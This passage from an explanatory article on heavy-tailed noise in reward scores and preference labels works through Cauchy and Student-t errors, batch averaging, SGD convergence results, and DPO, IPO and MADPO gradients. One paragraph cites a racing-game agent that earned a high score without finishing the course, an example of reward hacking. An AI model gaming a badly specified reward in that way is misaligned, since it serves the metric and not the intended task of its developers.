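# Heavy-tailed noise in rewards and preference labels, and what it does to gradient-based preference training

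## What is heavy-tailed noise, and how does human feedback become a training update?

In preference training, developers adjust a language model to fit judgements of its responses. Human annotators or another model provide these judgements as numeric ratings or comparisons ("response A is better than response B"). Training turns each judgement into a small correction to the model and averages many corrections into one update. Some of the judgements are wrong. This noise is heavy-tailed when most errors are small but very large ones, though rare, occur far more often than they would under a bell curve.

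Suppose a batch holds eight ratings on a ten-point scale: 6, 7, 5, 6, 8, 7, 6 and 3. Their average is 6. If the annotator typed the last rating as "3.00" and a software fault dropped the decimal point, the file would contain 300 and the average would rise to about 43. A range check would catch this error, but it would miss errors that stay within the scale. Argilla, a maker of data-annotation tools, sorted the responses in UltraFeedback, a widely used open preference dataset, by overall score. It found a strong mismatch between score and quality among the highest-rated responses, whose written critiques were negative.

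### Three meanings of "heavy-tailed"

Researchers use the term in three senses, and a theorem proved for one of them may fail for another.

The broadest sense of "heavy-tailed" compares a distribution's tail with an exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every positive t. This means the tail eventually lies above any exponential decay, however slow. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use a similarly mild notion. They study variables whose chance of exceeding x in size is at most 2·exp(−(x/K)^θ), where K sets the scale. Bell-curve tails correspond to θ = 2 and exponential tails to θ = 1, and Zhang, Li and colleagues describe the range below 1 as genuinely heavy. Every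 variable in this family still has finite moments of all orders (the moment of order k is the average of |X|^k), including a finite mean and variance.

Work on optimisation usually uses "heavy-tailed" in a stronger sense. *In-Expectation Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (Liu, 2026) assumes that the noise has a finite moment only of some order p between 1 and 2. Such noise has a mean, but its variance may be infinite.

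In the most extreme sense of "heavy-tailed", the mean does not exist. The standard example is the Cauchy distribution. Its positive and negative halves contribute infinite amounts of opposite sign to the average, so their sum is undefined.

We use "heavy-tailed" below in its broad sense and note each time whether the variance or the mean is also infinite. Strictly, no bounded quantity is heavy-tailed in any of these senses. This excludes a rating out of ten and, as Kwa and colleagues point out, the output of a reward model that accepts only finitely many texts. They count a distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over the range it covers, which seems the sensible way to read the term for real feedback.

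### The Student-t family

The Student-t distribution is convenient here because a single number, its degrees of freedom ν, sets the weight of its tails. Its density at a distance x from the centre, measured in units of a chosen scale, is

f(x) = C · (1 + x²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2), where C = Γ((ν+1)/2) / (√(νπ) · Γ(ν/2)).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and the constant C makes the total probability equal one. Far from the centre, the density shrinks like 1/|x|^(ν+1), so the chance of a value beyond x shrinks like 1/x^ν. That last exponent is the tail index, which for a Student-t is ν. Only moments of order below ν exist, and *Moments of Student's t-distribution* (Kirkby, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2019) gives formulas for them. The distribution is the Cauchy at ν = 1 and approaches the normal as ν grows.

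| Degrees of freedom | Whole-number moments that exist | Mean | Variance | Chance of a value more than 100 scale units from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cauchy) | none | none | none | about 0.6% (1 in 157) |
| 2 | order 1 | 0 | infinite | about 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |
| 3 | orders 1 and 2 | 0 | 3 | about 0.0002% (1 in 450,000) |
| 30 | orders 1 to 29 | 0 | 1.07 | about 2 × 10⁻³⁹ |
| Normal distribution | all | 0 | 1 | below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ |

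The chances in the last column come from the distribution functions. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Student distribution* gives the probability of a Cauchy value up to x as ½ + arctan(x)/π. Setting x to 100 and counting both tails gives the 0.6%. With 30 degrees of freedom, the curve is so close to normal that nobody would notice the difference in a batch of ratings.

Whether a variance is infinite depends only on the far tail. A variable whose chance of exceeding t in size is exp(−√t) is heavy-tailed, but all its moments are finite. It exceeds 100 about once in 22,000 draws, which is not very different from the rate for the Student-t with two degrees of freedom. The chance of exceeding 10,000 is one in a hundred million for the Student-t, but about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ for the other variable. A few thousand draws from either would usually contain no value beyond 100, so a sample of that size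 gives little direct evidence about the part of the tail that determines whether the variance is infinite.

Telling a power law from a normal distribution is much easier. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) compares 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with 10,000 from a Lomax distribution, which is a one-sided power law. The Lomax distribution has a tail index of 1.5, so its mean is finite but its variance is infinite. The normal draws all fit within a range of 10, while the Lomax draws included values around 400.

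One reason to model feedback errors with a Student-t distribution is a construction that Kirkby and colleagues reproduce. Suppose we draw a random precision from a gamma distribution with mean one, then draw a normal error whose variance is one divided by that precision. The error then has exactly a Student-t distribution. Applied to ratings, this describes annotators who make normally distributed errors but whose care varies from one rating to the next, with an occasional rating made with hardly any care. This makes the model plausible, but only data can show whether real feedback follows it.

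### From a judgement to a change in the model

A language model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are billions of adjustable numbers. A loss is a number that measures how badly the model's current output fits a piece of feedback. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter, giving how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. Training moves the parameters the opposite way. It does so for a batch of examples at a time, averaging their gradients:

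new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × average gradient.

The learning rate is a small number that sets the length of the step.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, currently 6, that predicts the eight ratings from the opening, and the loss is half the squared difference between prediction and rating. The gradient for each example is the prediction minus the rating. With the correct ratings, the average gradient is zero and the parameter doesn't change. With 300 as the last rating, the average gradient is about −37, and at a learning rate of 0.1 the parameter jumps from 6 to 9.7, above every rating the annotators actually gave.

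### Two routes from preferences to an update

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually fine-tune the language model on example responses first, then train a reward model, and then optimise the language model against that reward model (Lochab and Zhang, 2025, *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*).

The reward model is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score r(x, y) for a response y to a prompt x. Its training data are comparisons, each with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model:

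P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(margin), where the margin is the score of the response marked preferred minus the score of the other. The loss is 0.05 if the reward model scores the preferred response three points higher than the other, and 3.05 if it scores it three points lower.

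In the reinforcement-learning step, the language model writes responses and the reward model scores them. The update multiplies each response's gradient by a number based on its score. This number, called the advantage, is how much better the response scored than a reference value (in some methods, the average for a group of responses to the same prompt). Developers usually also subtract a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from the original model.

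The other route, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skips the reward model. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and it starts from the same penalised objective. The best possible model under that objective has a known form: multiply the original model's probability π₀(y|x) of each response by e^(r/β), then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for the reward gives

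r(x, y) = β · log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry formula the last term cancels. What remains is a loss in the language model's own probabilities:

DPO loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)] ).

The expression inside σ is again a margin, with the log-ratio in place of the score. DPO's loss uses only which response was preferred, with no external rating, even when the data began as numbers. For example, UltraFeedback scores each response on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. *Helpful or Safe?* describes how a binarized version, widely used in DPO-style training, collapses those four scores into one chosen-versus-rejected label per prompt.

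### Where the errors enter

Score noise is random error in a numerical rating. For example, an annotator who would normally give a response 7 might give it 4 on a bad afternoon. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) models the observed reward as the true reward plus an independent noise term. If that term has mean zero, the policy gradient stays correct on average and only its variance grows. A developer can then reduce the noise by paying several annotators and averaging their scores. This reasoning doesn't apply to Cauchy noise, which has no mean.

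Latent utility noise enters one step earlier, in the judgement behind a comparison. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes the standard model, in which an annotator has an unobserved utility for each response, a random disturbance shifts each utility, and the annotator picks the response with the higher shifted value. An annotator who skims a medical answer, misses a dangerous dosage and thinks the answer superb has made a huge error, but the dataset records only which response the annotator preferred. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, their difference follows a logistic distribution, and the choice probabilities are exactly those of the Bradley-Terry model. Both distributions have exponentially falling tails, so the usual model of preferences already includes light-tailed latent noise.

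A label flip is a recorded comparison that marks the worse response as preferred. Latent noise can cause one, and so can a clerical error, such as an annotator clicking the left-hand button when they meant the right-hand response. Numeric errors can also cause flips. If a poor response in UltraFeedback gets an undeserved top score and binarization then makes it the chosen response, DPO receives a flipped label that doesn't show how large the scoring error was.

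Persistent reward error is a fixed mistake that the reward model makes about a particular response. Kwa and colleagues write the reward as true utility plus an error term, and they cite an agent that Clark and Amodei described in 2016. Its developers had trained it to play a racing game using a badly chosen score, and it scored highly without completing the course. Scoring the same behaviour again would have given the same wrong number, so averaging repeated scores doesn't help. For this kind of error, "heavy-tailed" describes how errors are spread across the different responses a model might write, whereas for score noise it describes the spread of repeated ratings of one response.

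Persistent error can arise even when every annotator answers honestly. Dong and colleagues give an example with three responses, in which two-thirds of the pooled preferences favour the first over the second, two-thirds the second over the third, and two-thirds the third over the first. To match these preferences, the reward model would have to score the first response log 2 (about 0.69) above the second, the second log 2 above the third, and the third log 2 above the first. But these three differences must sum to zero, so no reward model can fit all three comparisons, and more data of the same kind would not change that. *RLNVR* (2025) argues more broadly that research on noisy rewards mostly assumes zero-mean Gaussian noise or adversarial noise with known bounds, while real feedback often has systematic biases.

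One kind of error can also become another, which makes them hard to tell apart afterward. A reward model trained on flipped labels may learn some of them as persistent errors. Lochab and Zhang compared a trained reward model with its own preference data and found that it scored the rejected response higher in roughly a quarter of the pairs, which they removed as contradictory. The removed pairs may include both flipped labels and correct labels on responses that the reward model misscored, and the disagreement looks the same in both cases.

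## Why can one extreme value outweigh the rest of a batch?

In the previous section's squared-error example, each rating's gradient was the residual, which is the prediction minus the rating. In a model with many parameters, the gradient is the residual times the gradient of the prediction, and this second factor doesn't depend on the recorded reward. If two predictions are equally sensitive to the parameters, a residual of 1,000 therefore produces a gradient 1,000 times as large as a residual of 1 does, however implausible the larger residual is.

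Suppose a batch holds 256 ratings of one response. Of these, 255 are off by 1, upward or downward at random, and the last is off by 1,000. The small errors mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about 16 (the square root of 255), which shifts the batch average by about 0.06. The single large error shifts it by 3.9, about 60 times as much.

### How a large sum comes about

In that example the large error was put in by hand, but heavy-tailed distributions produce such batches without help. Probabilists call this the principle of a single big jump: when a sum of independent heavy-tailed terms is very large, the usual reason is that one term is very large. *The Single Big Jump Principle in Physical Modelling* (2018) puts it in terms of tails. For n independent errors from the same distribution and a large threshold x,

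P(X₁ + … + Xₙ > x) ≈ P(largest term > x) ≈ n · P(X₁ > x).

*A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables* (2015) describes how two light-tailed terms contribute equally when their sum is large. For example, if two standard normal errors add up to 20, the pair (10, 10) has a probability density more than 10⁴³ times that of (20, 0). If the errors are Cauchy, (20, 0) has about 25 times the density of (10, 10). Exponentially distributed errors fall between these cases, because every split of 20 into two positive parts has the same density, e^(−20). This is one reason for using exponential decay as the boundary between light and heavy tails.

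The principle holds for subexponential distributions, even those with finite variance. They include power laws and also the exp(−√t) tail from the previous section, whose moments are all finite. The errors must also be close to independent. *On Sums of Conditionally Independent Subexponential Random Variables* (2008) studies how much dependence the principle allows and gives cases in which it fails. The principle would fail if a script dropped the decimal point from every rating in a file, because all the ratings would be too large and removing the largest would achieve little.

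How often a batch contains an extreme error depends on the tail index. A Cauchy error exceeds 100 in size with probability 0.64%, so a batch of 256 errors has none that large with probability 0.9936²⁵⁶, or about 20%. The other 80% or so of batches contain at least one. With Student-t errors, the share of batches containing one falls to 2.5% for two degrees of freedom and 0.06% for three.

### Larger batches

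Averaging more ratings, the usual remedy for noise, fails for Cauchy noise because the largest error grows in proportion to the batch size. The median size of the largest error is about 235 in a batch of 256 and about 940 in a batch of 1,024. Dividing by the batch size gives 0.92 in both cases, so the largest error contributes the same amount to the average.

The exact result is that the mean of n independent Cauchy draws has the same distribution as one draw. The proof uses the characteristic function, which is the average of e^(isX) as a function of s (i is the square root of −1) and which determines the distribution completely. For a standard Cauchy variable it equals e^(−|s|). Adding independent variables multiplies their characteristic functions, and dividing a variable by n replaces s with s/n. The characteristic function of the mean is therefore

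(e^(−|s|/n))ⁿ = e^(−|s|),

which is what we started with.

In a blog post that uses this argument, Rickert (2017) simulated 5,000 draws from a Cauchy distribution centred on zero and tracked their running average. The average ranged from −8 to 96 and was above 71 for a quarter of the run. According to the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, 1,000 data points estimate the mean of a Cauchy distribution no better than one does. The distribution still has a centre, which other summaries of the data, such as the median, can estimate.

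The Cauchy and normal distributions both belong to the family of stable distributions. A weighted sum of independent draws from a symmetric stable distribution has the same shape as one draw and differs only in scale. The characteristic function is e^(−|cs|^a), where c is the scale and a is the index. The index is 2 for the normal distribution and 1 for the Cauchy. Between these values it equals the tail index, so the mean is finite and the variance is infinite. Multiplying characteristic functions as before gives a rule for any weights w₁, …, wₙ:

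scale of w₁X₁ + … + wₙXₙ = c · (|w₁|^a + … + |wₙ|^a)^(1/a).

In an average every weight is 1/n, and the scale becomes c · n^(1/a − 1).

| Index a | Scale of the mean of 256 draws (one draw = 1) | Increase in batch size needed to halve the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 0.06 | 4 times |
| 1.5 | 0.16 | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 64 times |
| 1.1 | 0.60 | about 2,000 times |
| 1 (Cauchy) | 1 | no increase is enough |

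A Student-t distribution with between one and two degrees of freedom isn't stable, but averages of many draws from it approach a stable distribution with the same index. The scaling in the table therefore also applies to large batches of such errors.

Averaging helps whenever the index a is above 1, though it may help very little. It also makes extreme updates rarer, but more slowly than one might expect. For one error to push the average of b ratings past a distant threshold, it has to be b times as large as it would in a batch of one. The chance that a given error is that large is lower by a factor of b^a, but the batch contains b errors, so the overall chance changes by a factor of b^(1−a). Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Tail Laws for Nonlinear SGD with Infinite-Variance Gradients*, prove this for a broad class of training problems. With an index of 1.5, batches of 4 and 16 should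 cut the chance of a large error to 1/2 and 1/4 of its value for a single rating. In their simulations, the median ratios were 0.487 and 0.252.

### Smaller learning rates

A developer might instead keep the batch small and lower the learning rate, so that no single rating can move the model far. The one-parameter model from the previous section shows what this achieves. Its update is

x := x − h(x − r),

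where h is the learning rate and r is a new rating. (Temporal-difference learning, which estimates future rewards, uses an update of the same form.) Let each rating be the true value plus stable noise ε of scale c, and measure x from the true value. Each update then multiplies x by 1 − h and adds hε. After many updates, the starting value has faded and

x = h·ε(latest) + h(1−h)·ε(one step earlier) + h(1−h)²·ε(two steps earlier) + …

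This is a weighted sum, so the rule for weights applies. The weights raised to the power a form a geometric series with first term h^a and ratio (1−h)^a. Summing it gives

long-run scale of x = c · [h^a / (1 − (1−h)^a)]^(1/a).

| Learning rate h | a = 2 | a = 1.5 | a = 1.1 | a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.49 | 1 |

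The entries are in units of the noise scale c. For a small learning rate h, they scale roughly like h^(1 − 1/a). Under Cauchy noise (a = 1) that exponent is zero, so a smaller constant learning rate does not reduce the long-run error.

At a learning rate of h = 0.01, an error of 1,000 moves x by 10, and x then needs about 69 updates to recover half of that distance. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the same error moves x by only 1, but the recovery takes ten times as long, so ten times as many past errors affect x at any moment. The largest of ten times as many Cauchy errors is typically ten times as large, which offsets the smaller learning rate.

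Shrinking the learning rate during training doesn't solve the problem of Cauchy noise either. If h is 1/k at the k-th update, x is the average of the first k ratings, which is as noisy as a single rating. For any other schedule of rates between 0 and 1 that the developer fixes in advance, the weights on the errors and the weight on the starting value add up to one. The Cauchy scale of x is c times the total weight on the errors, so the noise is small only if x is still close to where it started. For example, after 50 updates at h = 0.01, the noise scale is only 0.39c, but x has moved only 39% of the way to the true value.

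If the index a is above 1, the 1/k schedule works because the scale of x shrinks to zero like k^(1/a − 1), although slowly when a is close to 1.

The same scaling holds beyond straight-line models with one parameter. Li and colleagues prove that for Student-t noise with index a between 1 and 2, typical errors scale as h^(1 − 1/a) for small h, provided that the average gradient pulls the parameters back towards the optimum strongly enough from every point. They also ran simulations with ten parameters and Student-t noise with 1.5 degrees of freedom, and measured the loss that only one run in 1,000 exceeded. Cutting the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.002 lowered this loss from about 3,026 to 381. The scaling law predicts a factor of 8.5 for this 25-fold cut, close to the factor of 8 that they found.

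The same simulations directly test the single-big-jump principle in training. Predictions based on the assumption that one large shock caused each extreme loss were within 11% of the measured values. Predictions from a normal distribution fitted to a sample of the noise were too low by factors of about 37 to 120.

### The failure result for plain gradient descent

The usual name for the training procedure described so far is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The standard reference for its failure under heavy-tailed noise is Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*. Their counterexample is the simplest possible loss, f(x) = x²/2, whose true gradient is x. The assumptions are as follows:

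- The noise ξ in the gradient has mean zero and a finite moment of some order below 2, but its variance is infinite.
- The learning rates are positive and don't depend on the gradients observed. They may shrink over time, and the developer may even choose them knowing the noise distribution.

One update turns x into (1 − h)x − hξ. Squaring this and averaging over the noise gives (1 − h)²x² + h² · E[ξ²], because the cross term has mean zero. Since E[ξ²] is infinite, the expected squared gradient is infinite after the first update and every later one. Jakovetić, Bajović and colleagues (2022), in *Nonlinear Gradient Mappings and Stochastic Optimization*, show that the variance is also infinite for strongly convex losses (bowl-shaped losses that curve upward at least as fast as some parabola). They avoid the problem by bounding each step, as gradient clipping does.

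The proof is correct, but a typical run can still go well when the average squared error is infinite. In the one-parameter model with a = 1.5 and h = 0.01, x is within about 0.16 noise units of the true value half of the time. The expected squared distance from that value is infinite because a small number of errors are enormous.

Fatkhullin, Hübler and Lan (2025) make this objection in *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* and call the counterexample "fairly artificial". They assume the gradients have a finite moment of some order p between 1 and 2, and measure error by the average of the distance raised to the power p. By this measure, plain SGD converges on strongly convex losses if the learning rate at update k is proportional to 1/k, and the developer doesn't need to know p. After T updates, the error is at most a constant divided by T^(p−1). For stable noise, p must be strictly below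 the index a because the moment of order a is infinite, as Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees*.

*Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) traces the first limit theorem for SGD under heavy-tailed noise to Krasulina in 1969. That theorem covered a single parameter and power-law noise.

Yamada, Sato and Iiduka (2026), in *Vanilla SGD with Momentum Survives Heavy-Tailed Noise*, keep the average loss as their measure but change the assumptions about the loss function. The usual convergence proof bounds the loss after an update by the loss before it, minus a term for progress, plus a term proportional to the squared length of the noisy gradient. With infinite variance, the last term has an infinite average, so the bound is useless. Yamada and colleagues assume that the true gradient changes more slowly over long distances,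 so that its change between two points is at most proportional to the distance between them raised to a power ν, with ν no greater than p − 1. The bound then uses the noisy gradient's length to the power 1 + ν instead of its square, and this has a finite average. The assumption excludes x²/2 on the whole line, so their theorems don't contradict the counterexample.

Their results also cover momentum, which replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones. Momentum is still vulnerable to extreme gradients, because the weights in that average are fixed and don't shrink when a gradient is unusually large.

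Even where plain SGD converges, it is unreliable. Fatkhullin and colleagues prove that keeping the chance of a bad final result to at most δ takes a number of samples that grows like a power of 1/δ. When the tail index is 1.5, making bad results ten times rarer takes about 100 times as many samples. For methods that clip or normalise the gradient, the number of samples grows only with powers of the logarithm of 1/δ.

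Neural networks add a further difficulty because their losses are not convex, so training usually aims for a point where the true gradient is small. At p = 1.5, halving the target gradient size multiplies the number of samples needed by 64 for plain SGD and by 32 for the best clipped or normalised methods. Fatkhullin and colleagues show that no constant or shrinking learning-rate schedule chosen in advance can improve the factor for plain SGD. At p = 2, both factors are 16.

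So the failure result is best read as a statement about reliability and speed when the index is between 1 and 2. These convergence theorems all assume that the noisy gradient is correct on average, so none of them covers Cauchy noise, which has no average.

### Heavy tails with a finite variance

When the variance is finite, averaging ratings and lowering the learning rate both reduce the noise at the usual rates. If one rating has variance σ², the average of n ratings has variance σ²/n. In the one-parameter model, the long-run variance of x is σ² · h/(2 − h), so the developer can make it as small as they like by lowering the learning rate h. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, plain SGD converges at the same rate as clipped SGD when the variance is finite. After k updates, the error is of order 1/k for strongly convex losses, and the size of the gradient is of order k^(−1/4) for non-convex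 losses.

Heavy-tailed errors still carry a larger risk of an occasional very bad update. For example, the average of a batch of 256 errors from a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a standard deviation of about 0.11. If that average were normally distributed, it would exceed 1 in size about once in 4 × 10¹⁹ batches. The single-big-jump approximation, which is 256 times the chance that one error exceeds 256 in size, gives about once in 30,000 batches, so a long training run could well include such a batch.

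Guarantees for individual runs are correspondingly weak. Fatkhullin and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Sadiev and colleagues for strongly convex losses, in which the number of samples plain SGD needs grows at least like 1/√δ as the allowed failure probability δ shrinks, even though the noise has finite variance.

A finite variance can also be too large to be useful, as Zhang and colleagues note. This matters for feedback because real scores always have some limit, which makes their variance finite. Suppose the errors follow a Cauchy distribution of scale 1 and the software rejects any error above 1,000 in size. It would reject only about one rating in 1,600, and the remaining errors would have a variance of about 636. The limit would hardly help with a batch of 256, because the largest error would usually be below 1,000 anyway. A developer would need about 64,000 ratings to bring the standard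 deviation of the average down to 0.1, compared with 100 if the errors had a variance of 1.

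## Does asking for a comparison instead of a score remove the problem?

Comparisons limit how far one extreme error can move the model, because the dataset records only which response the annotator preferred, but they don't limit the number of wrong labels. Under heavy-tailed noise, annotators pick the worse response much more often than the usual preference model predicts, even when the difference in quality is large.

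### The weight on each comparison

The slope of the comparison loss −log σ(m) with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m), so by the chain rule

gradient of the loss = −σ(−m) · (gradient of the margin).

The factor σ(−m) acts as a weight on the pair. It is 0.0067 at a margin of 5, 0.5 at zero and 0.9933 at −5, and it never exceeds 1. The same factor appears in reward-model training and in DPO. For DPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the gradient as

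−β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)],

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. A training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, and it does so more strongly when the model has the pair in the wrong order. This weighting is useful when the labels are right. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the language model degenerate.

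Suppose response A is truly better than response B by 5 units of utility. A latent error of 6 units in B's favour makes the annotator choose B, and so does an error of 6,000, so both produce the same label. Flipping the label changes the slope of the loss with respect to m, A's lead over B, from −σ(−m) to σ(m), which is always a change of exactly 1. In a batch of 256 comparisons, one flip therefore shifts the average slope by 1/256, or about 0.004. In the earlier batch of 256 ratings, a single error of 1,000 shifted the average by 3.9.

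This limit applies to each comparison, but one numeric error can affect several comparisons. If a prompt has four responses and software derives the comparisons from ratings, a response with a wildly inflated rating wins all three of its comparisons, so up to three labels flip.

### Choices under Cauchy noise

In the latent-utility model from the first section, the annotator picks A when the difference between the two noise terms is smaller than the true gap in utility. The probability of choosing A is therefore the distribution function of that difference, evaluated at the gap (Kallus, 2025, *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*). The noise distribution determines the choice model. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) gives two classic examples, the Gaussian noise of Thurstone's 1927 model and the Gumbel noise of Luce's 1959 model.

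If the difference between the disturbances follows a Cauchy distribution, the formula from the first section gives

P(A preferred to B) = ½ + arctan(gap/scale)/π.

The scale here describes the noise in the difference between the two responses. Independent Cauchy noise on each response, with half that scale, would produce the same noise in the difference, because the scales of independent Cauchy variables add. The table below sets the scale of the difference to 1 and compares the resulting choice probabilities with the logistic ones from the Bradley-Terry model.

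| True gap | Flips under logistic noise | Flips under Cauchy noise | Log-odds of the correct choice under Cauchy noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 25.0% | 1.10 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 14.8% | 1.75 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 6.3% | 2.70 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 3.2% | 3.42 |
| 100 | below 10⁻⁴⁰% | 0.3% | 5.75 |

Cauchy and logistic noise give similar flip rates on close pairs but very different ones on easy pairs. When the reward gap is large, doubling it only halves the flip rate under Cauchy noise, while under logistic noise each extra point of gap divides the flip rate by about 2.7. A researcher can therefore look for heavy-tailed latent noise by checking how often annotators get obvious comparisons wrong.

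With comparisons, averaging works again, even though the latent errors have no mean. If 256 annotators compare two responses whose true gap is 5, the expected share choosing the better one is 93.7%, with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. Four times as many annotators would halve that error. If the same people instead gave numeric scores with Cauchy errors, the average would be as noisy as a single score.

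### Why flips can still dominate an update

Suppose a dataset contains many comparisons with a true gap of 5 and Cauchy noise of scale 1, and the model's margin already equals the true gap. Each correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.0067, because the model has little left to learn from it. Each flipped pair has a weight of 0.993. The total pulls are

flipped pairs: 0.063 × 0.993 ≈ 0.062
correct pairs: 0.937 × 0.0067 ≈ 0.0063.

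The 6.3% of labels that are flipped contribute about ten times as much to the gradient as all the correct labels together, so training reduces the margin. As the margin shrinks, the correct pairs gain weight, and the two contributions cancel when it reaches log(0.937/0.063), or about 2.7. At that margin, a flipped pair has about 15 times the weight of a correct one, but correct pairs are about 15 times as common. Under logistic noise, the contributions would cancel at a margin of 5.

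Part of this shrinkage is correct calibration. A margin of 5 predicts that annotators will choose the better response 99.3% of the time, but they choose it 93.7% of the time, which is what a margin of 2.7 predicts. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule: the margin that minimises the average logistic loss is the log-odds of the annotators' choice, log(p/(1 − p)). A margin of 2.7 therefore correctly predicts how often annotators choose the better response, but it is only about half the true difference in utility.

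The balance at 2.7 also depends on the model being trained on many labels for the same pair, or treating similar pairs alike. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that preference datasets often have only one comparison per prompt. A flipped label may therefore be the only label for its pair. If the model is flexible enough to fit that pair separately, the loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the worse response.

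Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, demonstrate this kind of overfitting in a small experiment with three responses. They compared each pair once and obtained a consistent ranking. DPO converged to always producing the top-ranked response, however strong they made the penalty for drifting from the original model. The same would have happened if the labels had ranked a bad response first. They argue that RLHF with a separate reward model is less prone to this overfitting because, in practice, developers regularise the reward model, which keeps it from reaching the extreme scores that would fit such data perfectly.

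### What the bound leaves out

The weight σ(−m) multiplies the gradient of the margin, which has no fixed limit. In DPO, this gradient depends on the log-probabilities of both responses, each of which is a sum over the response's tokens. A response of 1,000 tokens contributes 20 times as many terms as one of 50 tokens, and some terms are more sensitive to the parameters than others. A long or unusual response can therefore produce a very large gradient even when its label is correct. Proofs about preference training often assume that this doesn't happen. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025), for example, assumes that the reward model's gradients are bounded.

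The bound also doesn't apply to a reward model trained on numeric ratings with squared error. In that case, the residual takes the place of the weight, and everything in the previous section applies.

Some methods use comparisons but replace the logistic loss. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO) as a cure for DPO's overfitting. Let h be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, before multiplication by β. IPO's loss is

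τ · (h − 1/(2τ))²,

where τ sets the strength of the penalty for drift, as β does in DPO. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the same loss without the leading τ, which changes the size of the steps but not the solution.

The slope of IPO's loss with respect to h is 2τh − 1, which grows in magnitude without limit as h becomes more negative. It is 11 times as steep at τh = −5 as at h = 0, and 101 times as steep at τh = −50, while the same ratio for DPO never exceeds 2. This growth comes from the model's own margin. The size of an annotator's latent error has no effect because IPO's labels are still binary.

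IPO is less fragile than you might expect from its squared loss, because that loss also keeps margins small. With perfectly consistent labels, the best scaled margin τh for a single pair is 0.5. If 6.3% of the labels are flipped, it is 0.437, a reduction of only 13%. The loss's unbounded slope becomes a problem if a pair's margin is already far from this target, for instance because training on other pairs has pushed it there.

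Reweighting the comparisons can remove the bound too. Rho's method, MADPO, first trains a reward model and then uses its margin r for each pair to decide how strongly DPO should learn from that pair. It aims for a policy margin of c·r, with the coefficient c above 1 for close pairs and below 1 for easy ones. To achieve this, it multiplies the DPO loss by

w = σ(c·r)/σ(r).

With c = 0.5, this weight is about 147 for a pair whose label contradicts the reward model by 10 points, and about 22,000 for a contradiction of 20 points. Such weights do no harm on average if the reward model's probabilities are right. Under those probabilities, a label contradicts a 20-point gap only once in about 500 million such comparisons, and that probability times the weight is only about 0.00005. If 1% of these labels are flipped, the product is 220. An overconfident reward model and a modest rate of flips are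 therefore enough to make the updates explode.

MADPO avoids this by setting the weight to 1 whenever the reward model's margin is below a negative threshold. Rho tested this cap by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. He inverted the labels of pairs with a large reward-model margin until the inverted pairs made up 30% of the training data, and he switched off gradient clipping. The length of the gradient spiked by orders of magnitude without the cap but stayed close to that of ordinary DPO with it.

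Rho describes the test as an extreme case, not a model of realistic annotation errors. The test supports the claim about stability for one model and one task, but it measured only the length of the gradient, so it does not show how many of the inverted preferences the model learned. Under the cap, each inverted pair still has the full weight that DPO would give it. Robust versions of the DPO loss try to reduce that remaining influence.

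### What a logistic fit recovers from other kinds of choices

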